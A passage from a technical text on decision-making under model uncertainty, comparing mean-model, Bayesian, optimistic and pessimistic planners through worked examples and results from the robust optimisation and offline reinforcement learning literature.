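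Luis and colleagues point out that adding the time step to the state ensures that no state repeats. The mean model is still wrong here, because p is the same unknown number every day. This means the probabilities at different states are no longer independent, so the other condition fails. The mean model would be right if the machine had a new, unrelated p each day.

Su and Petrik identify a related error in planners that keep the models separate but never update their weights. Suppose the owner has kept the machine and is offered 7 for it on the second day. With the original weights of 1/2 each, the machine seems to be worth 5.5, so the owner would sell. But a machine that is still running on the second day must be one that never breaks, so it is worth 10. Su and Petrik's algorithm avoids this mistake by recalculating the weights for each state and time step. Finding the best policy over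 several models is NP-hard when the policy can't use the history, and they prove only that their algorithm reaches a local maximum.

In operations research, the value of the stochastic solution is the gain from planning over all the models rather than the average one. For the machine, it is 2.5. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) estimates this value in simulated problems and reports a significant gain, which grows as the models vary more around a nominal one. A planner that uses the average model and has a good prior is therefore safest when its uncertainty is small.

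### When a tilt repairs the mean model and when it does harm

In the step-by-step scheme, the tilted value of keeping the machine solves

$$F = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{0.9\beta F}\Big)$$

F rises from 1.82 when β is zero to 3 when β is about 0.86. An optimist with a higher β keeps the machine, which cuts its average regret from 3.5 to 1.0. This is the lowest possible average regret, because the Bayes planner also keeps the machine.

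The optimist reaches this decision with a belief that is wrong every day. Near the threshold, it gives the durable machine a weight of about 0.91, but the right weight is 0.5 on the first day and 1 on any later day when the machine is still running. The optimism happens to offset the mistake of drawing a new p each day. A planner that holds p fixed for the whole run values the machine at 5.5 with no tilt, and it sells only if β is below about −0.32.

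When a moderately optimistic planner beats a neutral step-by-step planner in an experiment, the reason may be that the neutral planner is using the mean model. The result therefore doesn't show that the prior was wrong or that optimism is better than Bayesian planning.

Too much optimism can increase average regret. If the owner can sell the machine for 7, selling is right, because keeping it is worth only 5.5 on average. The mean-model planner sells and has an average regret of 1.5. An optimist with β above about 2.3 values the machine at more than 7 and keeps it, which doubles the average regret to 3.0.

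Optimism does more damage when the uncertain process is a cost. Suppose a leak costs 1 a day and either stops after the first day or never stops, with equal probability. Waiting costs either 1 or 10, with an average of 5.5, but the mean model puts the cost at 1.82. A plumber would fix the leak at once for 1.5. The mean-model planner correctly pays the plumber and has an average regret of 0.25. A step-by-step optimist with β above about 0.80 expects the leak to stop and waits. If it never updates its belief, it keeps waiting every day, and its average regret is 4.25.

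The value of waiting is a concave function of the leak's chance of continuing, so the mean model overvalues waiting. If the plumber charged 3, even the mean-model planner would wait, with an average regret of 3.5. Pessimism helps in this case. A planner with β below about −0.86 would call the plumber and reduce its average regret to 1.0. The sign of the useful correction depends on whether the mean model undervalues or overvalues the uncertain option, which a planner can't tell from the amount of uncertainty alone.

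Updating the prior limits the harm. If the leak continues after the first day, the optimist can rule out the model in which it stops, and no tilt can give that model positive probability again. The optimist then calls the plumber at the original price of 1.5. Waiting one day before paying has an average cost of about 1.68 and an average regret of about 0.43, a tenth of the regret from waiting forever.

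The hiker also needs to update her belief. With a fixed belief, a step-by-step planner with unlimited resources either fords every time or goes straight to the bridge, so its average regret is 0.97 or 1.44. No value of β lowers this to the Bayes planner's 0.64. If she updates after a failed attempt, even mean-model planning matches the Bayes plan.

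## Gains and losses when the prior is wrong

If the prior is right, a tilt cannot improve on the Bayes planner's average regret. Now suppose that the models really occur with probabilities ν, which differ from the prior μ. The planner still chooses its policy using μ, but the average regret it actually incurs depends on ν:

$$\bar R_\nu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta)\big]$$

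Over many similar decisions, ν describes how often each model occurs; for a single decision, it can put all its weight on the true model. A Bayes planner with ν as its prior would have the lowest average regret, but ν isn't available to a planner that starts from μ.

### The break-even weight

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and an unknown action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.9. Let w be the true weight on the 0.9 case. The unknown action's average reward is 0.2 + 0.7w, which equals 0.5 when w is 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that weight, the safe action has the lower average regret.

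| True weight on θ = 0.9 | Average regret, safe | Average regret, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3/7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

A neutral planner with a prior weight of 0.5 takes the unknown action whatever the value of w. A pessimistic planner with β below about −0.83 takes the safe action, and does better than the neutral planner if w is below 3/7. At w = 0.2, its average regret is 0.16 lower than the neutral planner's.

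Small errors in the prior do no harm here. Under the prior, the unknown action has an expected advantage of 0.05, which shrinks by 0.007 for each 0.01 by which the prior overstates the probability of the good model. The advantage disappears when the overstatement reaches about 0.07. Beyond that, the neutral planner's loss grows linearly with the error.

An optimistic planner can gain in the same way. If the safe action gives a reward of 0.6, the neutral planner chooses it. An optimistic planner that takes the unknown action instead has lower average regret than the neutral planner whenever the true weight is above the break-even value of 4/7.

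Doubt about the prior therefore does not justify pessimism on its own. Suppose the safe action yields 0.5 again, and the true weight is 0.3 in half of all cases and 0.7 in the other half. The pessimist gains 0.09 in the first half and loses 0.19 in the second, so it is 0.05 worse off on average, the same as if the prior had been right. To lower average regret, a pessimist needs some reason to think that the prior overrates the action it would otherwise choose. It can have such a reason when its data cover some actions much less well than others.

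### A floor for pessimists and a ceiling for optimists

Pessimism does have one advantage that doesn't depend on the direction of the error. The algebra that gave the tilted value F(β) holds for any belief, so we can put ν in place of Nature's choice:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[V] = F(\beta) + \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\psi^*)\big]$$

The second divergence is never negative. If β is negative, dropping it can only lower the right-hand side, which leaves

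$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[V] \;\ge\; F(\beta) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}{|\beta|}$$

This guarantees that, whatever ν is, the action's true average value is at least its tilted value minus a penalty for how far the prior was from the truth. At β = −1, the unknown action has a tilted value of 0.490. If the true weight on θ = 0.9 is 0.3, the divergence is 0.082, so the guaranteed value is 0.490 − 0.082 = 0.408, and the actual value is 0.41. The two are close because the true weight is near 0.33, the weight that the tilted belief gives that model. If the true weight is 0.1, the guaranteed value drops to 0.12, while the actual value is 0.27.

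A pessimist picks the action with the highest tilted value, so its choice also has the highest guarantee for its β, whatever the size of the error. A mild pessimist's guarantee starts from a higher tilted value than a strong pessimist's but falls faster as divergence grows, so it is better for small errors and worse for large ones. For an error of 0.082, the best guarantee is 0.41, at β of about −1.2. This is the lowest value the action could have with an error of that size.

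If β is positive, the sign of the dropped term reverses and so does the inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[V] \;\le\; F(\beta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}{\beta}$$

Optimistic planning gives only an upper bound on an action's value. At β = +1, the unknown action has a tilted value of 0.61. If θ is certain to be 0.2, the divergence is 0.69, so the upper bound is 0.61 + 0.69 = 1.30, although the action is worth only 0.2. Such a bound doesn't protect someone who must decide once and accept the result. Upper bounds are still useful in other settings. Statisticians solve best-case problems to find one end of a confidence interval for the best achievable reward, and a planner that can test an action repeatedly will find out when its estimate was too high.

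The pessimist's guarantee has two limits. First, it covers value but not regret. If θ is certain to be 0.9, the safe action yields the guaranteed 0.5 but still has a regret of 0.4. Second, if the truth includes a model that the prior excludes, the divergence is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

Planners that use an uncertainty set have a similar guarantee. If the set contains the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence, then the worst-case value is a lower limit on the true value with at least that confidence. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, notes that this way of choosing the set is often too cautious, because a smaller set can be enough to guarantee the value of the one decision the planner takes.

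*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) argues that solving a worst-case problem is, in a rigorous statistical sense, the optimal way to turn data into decisions. That conclusion depends on valuing reliable performance guarantees, and it doesn't imply that worst-case decisions have the lowest average regret.

### Small deviations from an estimated model

A model estimated from data is almost never exactly right, so estimated models are a natural place to test small tilts. In the 2021 paper, Gotoh and colleagues study a planner that chooses a quantity x, such as how much stock to order, and receives a reward f(x, Y) that depends on an uncertain outcome Y. The planner has only n independent past outcomes to work from. The neutral planner maximises average reward over them, a method called sample average approximation.

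The pessimist and the optimist play the earlier game with Nature, which here reweights past outcomes subject to a penalty based on KL divergence or a similar smooth measure. Gotoh and colleagues write the deviation parameter as δ, positive for pessimism and negative for optimism, the opposite of β's sign convention here. Because the reweighting acts on outcomes, it responds to chance as well as to ignorance of the true frequencies.

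For β near zero, the pessimistic, neutral and optimistic solutions form a single smooth curve. With a one-dimensional decision and KL divergence, the curve near the neutral solution is

$$x(\beta) \approx x(0) + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, f')}{|G''|}$$

Here f′ is the extra reward from a slightly larger x, the covariance is taken over the past outcomes, and G″ is the curvature of average reward at the neutral solution. If a larger x adds reward mainly when rewards are already high, the covariance is positive. An optimist then chooses a larger x than the neutral solution and a pessimist chooses a smaller one, and the two shifts are the same size for equal β.

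Gotoh and colleagues illustrate their results with an inventory problem. The figures below come from the exact solution of a simple version. A shop buys goods at 1 each and sells them at 4, and unsold goods are worthless. Demand follows an exponential distribution, in which small demands are the most common and very large ones are rare, with an estimated mean of 100. The neutral order is 100 × ln 4, or about 139. The pessimist gives more weight to low demand, which favours a smaller order. With a β of about −0.00027, it orders 5 per cent less. β is this small because rewards are in the hundreds.

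| Order compared with neutral | Expected reward | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less | 160.4 | 179 |
| 5% less | 161.1 | 189 |
| neutral | 161.4 | 198 |
| 5% more | 161.1 | 207 |
| 10% more | 160.5 | 215 |

Expected reward changes little in either direction. The neutral order maximises it, so the slope there is zero and the loss grows with the square of the deviation from that order. A change of 5 per cent loses about 0.25, and a change of 10 per cent loses about 1. By contrast, the standard deviation changes by about 9 for each 5 per cent, falling with pessimism and rising with optimism.

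### Sensitivity to errors in the model

The spread of rewards determines how much harm a wrong model can do. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, Gotoh and colleagues define sensitivity as the rate at which a decision's worst-case expected reward falls as the uncertainty set begins to expand around the estimated model. As with a single decision, this rate depends on the reward's standard deviation when KL divergence from the estimated model is capped, and on its variance when that divergence is penalized.

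A cautious planner thus gives up an amount of expected reward that is second order in the deviation and gets a first-order reduction in sensitivity. An optimist gives up a similar amount under the estimated model but becomes more sensitive. This is because the neutral solution already has the highest expected reward under that model, so a mild optimist would choose a different solution only if its rewards were more spread out.

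If robustness matters, this is a strong argument for a little pessimism, since the first small step reduces expected reward by almost nothing. But the argument depends on how the model is likely to be wrong. If the uncertainty set limits the total change in probability, sensitivity is half the gap between the best and worst rewards. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a decision that is robust under one type of set can be less robust than the neutral decision under another. The L1 Wasserstein metric, a common distance, measures how far demand itself would have to shift. In their inventory problem, it gives every order the same sensitivity, so a planner using it would have no reason to prefer a smaller order.

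### Beating the neutral solution on new data

The shop's earnings depend on the true mean demand, which may not be 100. To compare planners fairly, we should average the reward over all the samples the shop might have seen. Gotoh and colleagues show that some small deviation from the neutral solution, either pessimistic or optimistic, generally has a higher average reward on new data.

The neutral solution (β = 0) maximises average reward in the sample. Average reward on new data is also a smooth function of β, but it would peak at exactly β = 0 only by coincidence. A little optimism increases it if the slope there is positive, and a little pessimism does if the slope is negative.

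Two things set the slope in the inventory problem. Suppose the shop knows that demand is exponential but estimates the mean from n past demands, and orders some multiple k of its estimate. The neutral multiple is ln r, where r is the price for goods that cost 1. A pessimist with a fixed KL budget uses a lower multiple and an optimist a higher one. A lower multiple makes the order vary less from sample to sample, which favours pessimism. But ordering too little loses more than ordering too much by the same amount, which favours optimism. If m is the true mean, the average reward over samples is

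$$m\Big[r\Big(1 - \big(1+\tfrac{k}{n}\big)^{-n}\Big) - k\Big]$$

and the best multiple is k = n(r^{1/(n+1)} − 1).

With ten past demands and a price of 4, the best multiple is 1.343 instead of the neutral 1.386. Ordering about 3 per cent less than the neutral amount raises the shop's average reward from 152.17 to 152.26 when m is 100. With a price of 20, ordering about 4.5 per cent more raises the average from 1,554.9 to 1,555.7. The best adjustment switches from ordering less to ordering more at a price of about 7.9, where the neutral order is best.

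The neutral shop treats its estimated mean as exact, much as the owner replaced two possible machines with one average machine. A tilt of the right sign partly corrects that mistake. The revised 2023 text by Gotoh and colleagues also allows for a systematic error in the neutral decision, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n and can shift the best deviation in either direction.

This result has limited use because the planner has to know which sign to choose. Here the right sign depends on the price, which the shop knows, and on the shape of demand, which it usually doesn't know. Gotoh and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the deviation may be difficult when data are limited, and a deviation of the wrong sign lowers average reward. If the right sign is optimistic, the planner also accepts more sensitivity for a very small gain. Optimistic problems can also be harder to solve, because rewarding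 spread can give the objective several peaks.

The argument also needs a decision that the planner can adjust gradually, unlike the choice between safe and unknown.

### The limit of large data

Lam's conclusion seems to contradict this one. He proves that, as the sample grows, no method in a wide class can improve on the neutral solution. The class includes worst-case planning with KL-type and Wasserstein sets, and methods that add a penalty to the objective. Gotoh and colleagues say the result also covers optimistic planning.

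The proof follows from the shape of regret near the best decision. Let λ measure the strength of the deviation. The planner's decision misses the best one by sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n, plus a shift Kλ that the deviation causes. Regret is roughly half the curvature H times the square of the total error:

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{H}{2}\Big(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n} + \lambda K\Big)^2 = \frac{HY^2}{2n} + \frac{H\lambda^2K^2}{2} + \frac{H\lambda KY}{\sqrt n}$$

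Y is random with mean zero. The first term is the neutral planner's regret. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the other two terms become negligible relative to the first, so the deviation makes no difference. If λ shrinks more slowly, the middle term dominates and the deviation increases regret. If λ shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, the middle term raises average regret. The last term averages zero but makes regret more variable, which makes the deviation even worse for anyone who wants to avoid large regrets.

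The theorem compares the parts of regret that shrink as 1/n. Lam shows that a deviation with λ proportional to 1/n can still lower average regret by an amount that shrinks as 1/n², too small to appear in that comparison. Both effects are visible in the inventory problem, with a price of 4 and a true mean of 100:

| Past demands | Average regret, neutral | Average regret, best multiple | Reduction |
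|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.98 | 27.06 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9.20 | 9.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.0009 |

As the sample grows from 10 demands to 100, regret falls to about a tenth of its earlier value and the reduction falls to about a hundredth. Gotoh and colleagues also use sample size to explain the difference between their result and Lam's, since theirs holds for moderate samples and Lam's holds in the limit of large samples.

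Lam adds that the change in regret on any particular sample is much larger than the average gain. With ten past demands, the difference between the two orders' rewards has a standard deviation of about 1.8 across samples, twenty times the average gain of 0.09, so a shop could follow the better rule for years without seeing the gain in its accounts. The smaller order does better in only about 44 per cent of samples, but it does better on average because it saves more when the neutral order is too large than it loses otherwise.

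A deviation that doesn't shrink as data arrive eventually does harm. If the shop always orders 5 per cent less than the neutral amount, it does better on average with up to twelve past demands and worse with thirteen or more. With unlimited data, it would still lose about 0.25 per order.

Lam extends the result to planners that average over a posterior. In smooth problems with a well-behaved prior, the untilted Bayesian solution and the neutral solution become equally good to first order, and a tilt that fades with the data gives no first-order improvement. A wrong prior therefore matters less as data accumulate, provided that it doesn't exclude the truth. These results assume many independent observations for each quantity the planner chooses and a reward that changes smoothly with the decision.

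## Planning from fixed data: when pessimism does well

Lam's results assume many observations of every option the planner can choose, but records of past decisions rarely cover all the options well. A hospital may have records of thousands of patients on its usual treatment and only a handful on each alternative, and it may have to set a policy from those records without running a trial. In reinforcement learning, this is called the offline or batch setting, where the planner is given data and can't collect more before committing to a policy.

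### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten options are equally good, and a planner estimates the value of each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one overstates its option's value by an average of about 1.54. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two options and 2.51 with a hundred. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also misled the hiker when she chose among ten fords.

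When all the options are equally good, the chosen option does worse than estimated, but no other choice would have been better. The curse does harm when options differ in quality and the planner has much more data on some than on others. An estimate from one observation is far noisier than an estimate from a hundred, so the highest estimate tends to belong to a poorly sampled option, whether or not that option is good.

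Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study planners that correct for this by giving each option the score

$$\text{sample mean} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

and choosing the highest. Here n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive one is optimistic, and at zero the planner simply picks the highest sample mean. (This α has nothing to do with the one that limited the policy in the step-by-step scheme.)

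The score is closely related to the tilted belief. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the prior is flat, the planner's belief about an option's mean is normal with variance 1/n. A KL budget of η for each option then lowers the option's value by √(2η)/√n, which is this score with α = −√(2η). A fixed penalty per unit of KL instead lowers the value by |β|/(2n), which shrinks faster as n grows.

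This example has eleven options, each with rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. The good option has a mean reward of 0.7 and the other ten have a mean of 0.5. The table gives the chance that each planner picks the good option.

| Data | Pessimist (α = −3) | Highest sample mean (α = 0) | Optimist (α = +3) | Bayes planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good option 100 times, others once each | 98% | under 1% | almost 0 | 95% |
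| Good option once, others 100 times each | under 1% | 52% | over 99% | under 1% |

The Bayes planner in the last column has a normal prior for each mean, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives a single observation a weight of only 1 per cent, so one lucky result hardly changes its estimate. When the good option is the well-sampled one, it does nearly as well as the pessimist without any tilt. Much of the argument for pessimism with fixed data is therefore that planners shouldn't trust raw sample means, and a reasonable prior also addresses that problem.

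### Maximum regret does not separate the planners

Xiao and colleagues first compare planners by maximum regret, averaging regret over the data the planner might have received. They fix the number of observations of each option and let the true means take any values between 0 and 1, with noise no more extreme than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

If the options are in order of their counts, from the smallest n₁ to the largest, every planner's maximum regret is at least

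$$c\,\max_m \sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\log m)}{n_m}}$$

where c is a fixed constant. The proof relies on the fact that no planner's maximum regret can be lower than the Bayes planner's average regret under any prior. One of the priors it uses makes a single option, drawn at random from the m least-sampled ones, slightly better than the rest. The proof then works out how often even the Bayes planner picks the wrong option.

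The matching upper bound covers a whole range of planners. Let B = √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of options and δ is a small probability that depends on k and on the smallest count. For every α between −B and B, maximum regret is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample mean is within B/√n of the true mean. The adjustment adds at most B/√n more, so the errors on the best option and the chosen option total at most 4B/√n_min. This upper bound matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic, neutral and optimistic planners all come close to the lowest possible maximum regret.

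This result gives a planner little help in choosing α because the criterion behind it is coarse. Both bounds can depend entirely on the least-sampled option. A pessimist can miss that option when it is the best one, and an optimist can take it when it is bad. With ten options and 1,000 observations of the least-sampled one, the upper bound on regret is still about 0.70, and regret can never exceed 1.

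### Which options the data cover

Xiao and colleagues therefore derive bounds that depend on the problem. A pessimistic planner does well if at least one good option is well sampled. An optimistic planner does well if, for at least one good option, all the worse options are well sampled, because the data then rule out the bad ones. For the planner that picks the highest sample mean, the bound is small only if a good option and all the options worse than it are well sampled.

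Suppose each option's true mean is within bᵢ of its sample mean, and the pessimist picks the option with the highest lower limit, which is the sample mean minus bᵢ. The pessimist's regret is then at most 2b, where b is the best option's margin, however badly the data cover the other options. This is because the chosen option's true mean is at least its lower limit, which is at least the best option's lower limit, which is at most 2b below the best option's true mean.

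To see how often each condition holds, Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k options, drawn at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The pessimist's bound is lower than the optimist's with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

which is one half for two options and 99.6 per cent when five of ten options are well sampled. The pessimist can count on the best sampled option, while the optimist's guarantee is only as good as the worst unsampled one. The optimist's bound is therefore better only if the sampled options are exactly the m worst.

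The proposition compares upper bounds, which may not reflect actual regret, but the five-of-ten case suggests that actual regret differs too. The pessimist gets the best of five random options, which ranks 1.8 out of ten on average. The optimist takes one of the unsampled five based on a single noisy observation, so its choice ranks only a little better than 5.5 on average. People who collect data also tend to favour options they expect to work, so a good option is more likely to be well sampled.

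Xiao and colleagues checked the bounds in simulations with 100 options, whose means fell from 1 in steps of 0.01. In one data set, the best option supplied 30 per cent of the observations and the other 99 shared the rest equally. In another, the tenth-best option supplied the 30 per cent. The pessimist had the lowest regret in both data sets. The optimist had the lowest regret when the data contained very few observations of the best option, or of the ten best, and many of the others. Each comparison averaged 500 runs.

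With two options, the pessimist and the optimist each did best in half of the problems. A further test used up to 10,000 problems for each number of options, with a random half or quarter of the options well sampled. As the number of options grew, the share of problems in which the pessimist did best quickly approached 100 per cent.

### Two ways of weighting problems

No planner does best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any planner, there is a problem where some other planner with near-optimal maximum regret has lower regret by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, one where option 1 is better and one where option 2 is better. In each problem, a rule biased towards the better option does extremely well, but no single rule can match both of these biased rules.

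However, the theorem concerns a ratio of two regrets, and both can be tiny. In the pair of problems used in the proof, with 100 observations of each option, the unbiased rule's regret is less than one trillionth. A biased rule's regret is much smaller still, but the difference is negligible in practice.

To separate the planners, Xiao and colleagues divide regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when that option is already known. On this measure, the pessimist is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, while the ratio for the optimist and for the highest sample mean can grow without limit relative to that factor. The criterion gives less weight to regret when the data barely cover the best option, which is reasonable if the planner is judged on how well it used its data. Someone who cares about average regret under a prior has no reason to adopt those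 weights, and Xiao and colleagues offer the result only as a characterisation of pessimism.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Xiao and colleagues' planners make a single choice, so their problem has no states or transitions. In a plan with many steps, an action's estimated value includes estimates of what happens later, and the optimizer's curse can occur at every step.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the pessimistic score to such plans. Its pessimistic value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state and subtracts a penalty Γ. It then chooses the action with the highest result in each state. The penalty is the bonus that optimistic learners use to encourage exploration, with its sign reversed. In a version for small state spaces in *Towards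 Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of that action in that state, or 1 if there are none.

Let ι be the amount by which the planner underestimates an action at one step, given its estimates for later steps. If π̂ is the planner's policy and π* the best one, Jin and colleagues show that

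$$\text{regret} \le -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]$$

when the planner always takes the action it values most. The first sum covers the states and actions that the planner's own policy visits. Because the planner chose that policy with the same data, it tends to go where its estimates are too high, which makes ι negative and adds to regret. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The second sum follows the best policy and reflects what the data leave uncertain about it.

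If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. The first sum then can't increase regret, and what remains is

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h]$$

This is the single-decision bound of 2b, summed over the steps of the best policy's path. If that path has ten steps with a penalty of 0.02 each, regret is at most 0.4. If the data never include one essential step, the penalty there can be as large as the value of the whole plan, and the bound guarantees nothing. The data for the steps can come from different runs. For example, one traveller may have recorded the first half of a good route and another the second half.

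Jin and colleagues prove that in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the plan. Xiao and colleagues found pessimistic and optimistic methods equally good, but both results can be true because the two papers use different criteria. Xiao and colleagues explain that Jin and colleagues' optimality result gives each problem a weight based on the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

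### Overestimates and underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from a bound that applies to any decision. Suppose a planner maximises an estimate f̂ instead of the true value f. Its regret is at most

$$\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)] + [f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big) + \sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the planner does not badly underestimate. The second is small only if the planner does not badly overestimate any policy. Underestimating many poor policies does no harm, but a single large overestimate can lead the planner to choose a poor policy.

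A planner that takes its data at face value therefore has a good guarantee only if it is fairly certain about every policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that this is rarely possible in real tasks, because most policies are bad and the data contain little information about most of them. The planner will probably overestimate some of these bad policies and choose one. Their argument fits the example with ten poor options and one observation of each, but both concern planners that ignore prior knowledge.

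Buckman and colleagues' pessimistic planner subtracts a fraction c of each policy's uncertainty from its estimated value. The uncertainty terms in their bound are (1 + c)u + (1 − c)U, where u is the uncertainty of a given policy and U is that of the most uncertain policy. With u = 0.1 and U = 0.8, these terms add up to 0.9 without pessimism (c = 0) and 0.2 with full pessimism (c = 1). Buckman and colleagues say that the best value of c generally lies between these extremes. Their bound doesn't show this, because U is at least as large as u, so raising c to 1 never makes the bound worse. The case for moderate pessimism therefore has to rest on typical performance.

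They also describe a second kind of pessimism, which penalises a policy for departing from the one that collected the data. It is simpler because it needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. If the penalty is strong enough, the planner imitates the policy that collected the data. Imitation works badly when a few expert runs are mixed with many random ones, whereas a planner that penalises uncertainty can still use the expert runs.

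### How large the uncertainty set should be

Pessimism from fixed data can also mean planning for the worst case over a set of models. Wang, Sun and Zou (2024), in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, build a rectangular set around the observed transition frequencies. Its radius at each state and action is R + κ, where R allows for differences between the environment that produced the data and the one where the planner will act, and κ shrinks as observations accumulate. The data need to cover only the states and actions that one good policy would visit under any model in the set that R defines.

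The obvious choice is to make κ large enough that the set contains the true model with high probability. For total variation, which measures how much probability Nature can move, Wang and colleagues obtain a guarantee with

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 observations of an action, κ is 0.70. A planner that lets Nature move 70 per cent of the probability after 1,000 observations is hardly using its data. Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee with κ = log(SA/δ)/n, which here is about 0.01. This smaller set may exclude the true model, but it is still large enough to keep the planner from overestimating values by much. As with Lam's point about single decisions, a planner needs protection for the value of its policy and not for every transition probability.

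### Bayesian planners that drop the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dispute the need for pessimism. They point out that many pessimistic methods in effect assume the worst reward for any action missing from the data, and so can never discover that such an action is good.

Their illustration has two arms and 100 rounds. One arm gives a reward of 1 half of the time, and the data cover it well. The other arm never appears in the data. A planner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the known arm. A Bayes planner tries the unknown arm and keeps choosing it if it does well. If the unknown arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, ten trials of it give the same expected reward as ten rounds with the known arm. Choosing whichever arm then looks better for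 the remaining 90 rounds raises the expected total from 50 to about 60.

This gain depends on the planner reacting to the results. If it had to pick one arm for all 100 rounds, either arm would be worth 50 on average, and dropping the penalty would gain nothing. The example is therefore a good argument against pessimism only for planners that can adapt after deployment.

For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which trains 100 models on the data and treats them as equally likely. It trains its policy in imagined runs, keeping one model fixed throughout each run, as a Bayes planner should. The policy remembers the current run, so it can adapt. NEUBAY ends an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, and it uses this cutoff in place of a penalty.

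These runs often last 64 to 512 steps, while most earlier methods used 20 or fewer. When a run ends early, the planner has to estimate the remaining value, and that estimate is prone to the optimizer's curse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter cut-off that shortened the runs, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

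NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 data sets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. On the 12 D4RL benchmark tasks just mentioned, the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6. On 9 similar tasks from the NeoRL benchmark, where the data come from less varied behaviour, NEUBAY scored 64.7 and the best method scored 73.3. In mazes that a simulated ant has to cross, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best other method that learns a transition model scored 64.9.

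The results across data sets broadly fit the theory. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage, where the data contain decent behaviour but little else.

Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to their own planner, which is a fairer test of pessimism than a comparison between different methods. The table shows average scores for each penalty strength. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the planner scored zero.

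| Tasks | None | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt on average, but on some tasks a penalty helped a great deal. On one data set of medium-quality behaviour from a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours the planner without a penalty, because the other settings stayed at the values that worked best without one. Ni and colleagues chose those settings by running policies in the true environment. This is common practice and their rivals did the same, but a planner with only fixed data could not do it.

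A version of NEUBAY trained without memory can't adapt during a run. It scored 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 66.8 on the NeoRL ones, so adaptation explains little of the full version's performance there. In the ant mazes, removing memory lowered the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, describe a method they call pessimism-free. It trains ten models and reweights them with an exponential, as a tilted belief does. The weights depend on how well each model agrees with the planner's current value estimates, so the method doesn't deliberately favour good or bad models. Its average score was 91.2 on 18 D4RL data sets, against 88.2 for the strongest pessimistic rival, with four training runs per data set.

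Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.06, so the evidence for an advantage is modest.

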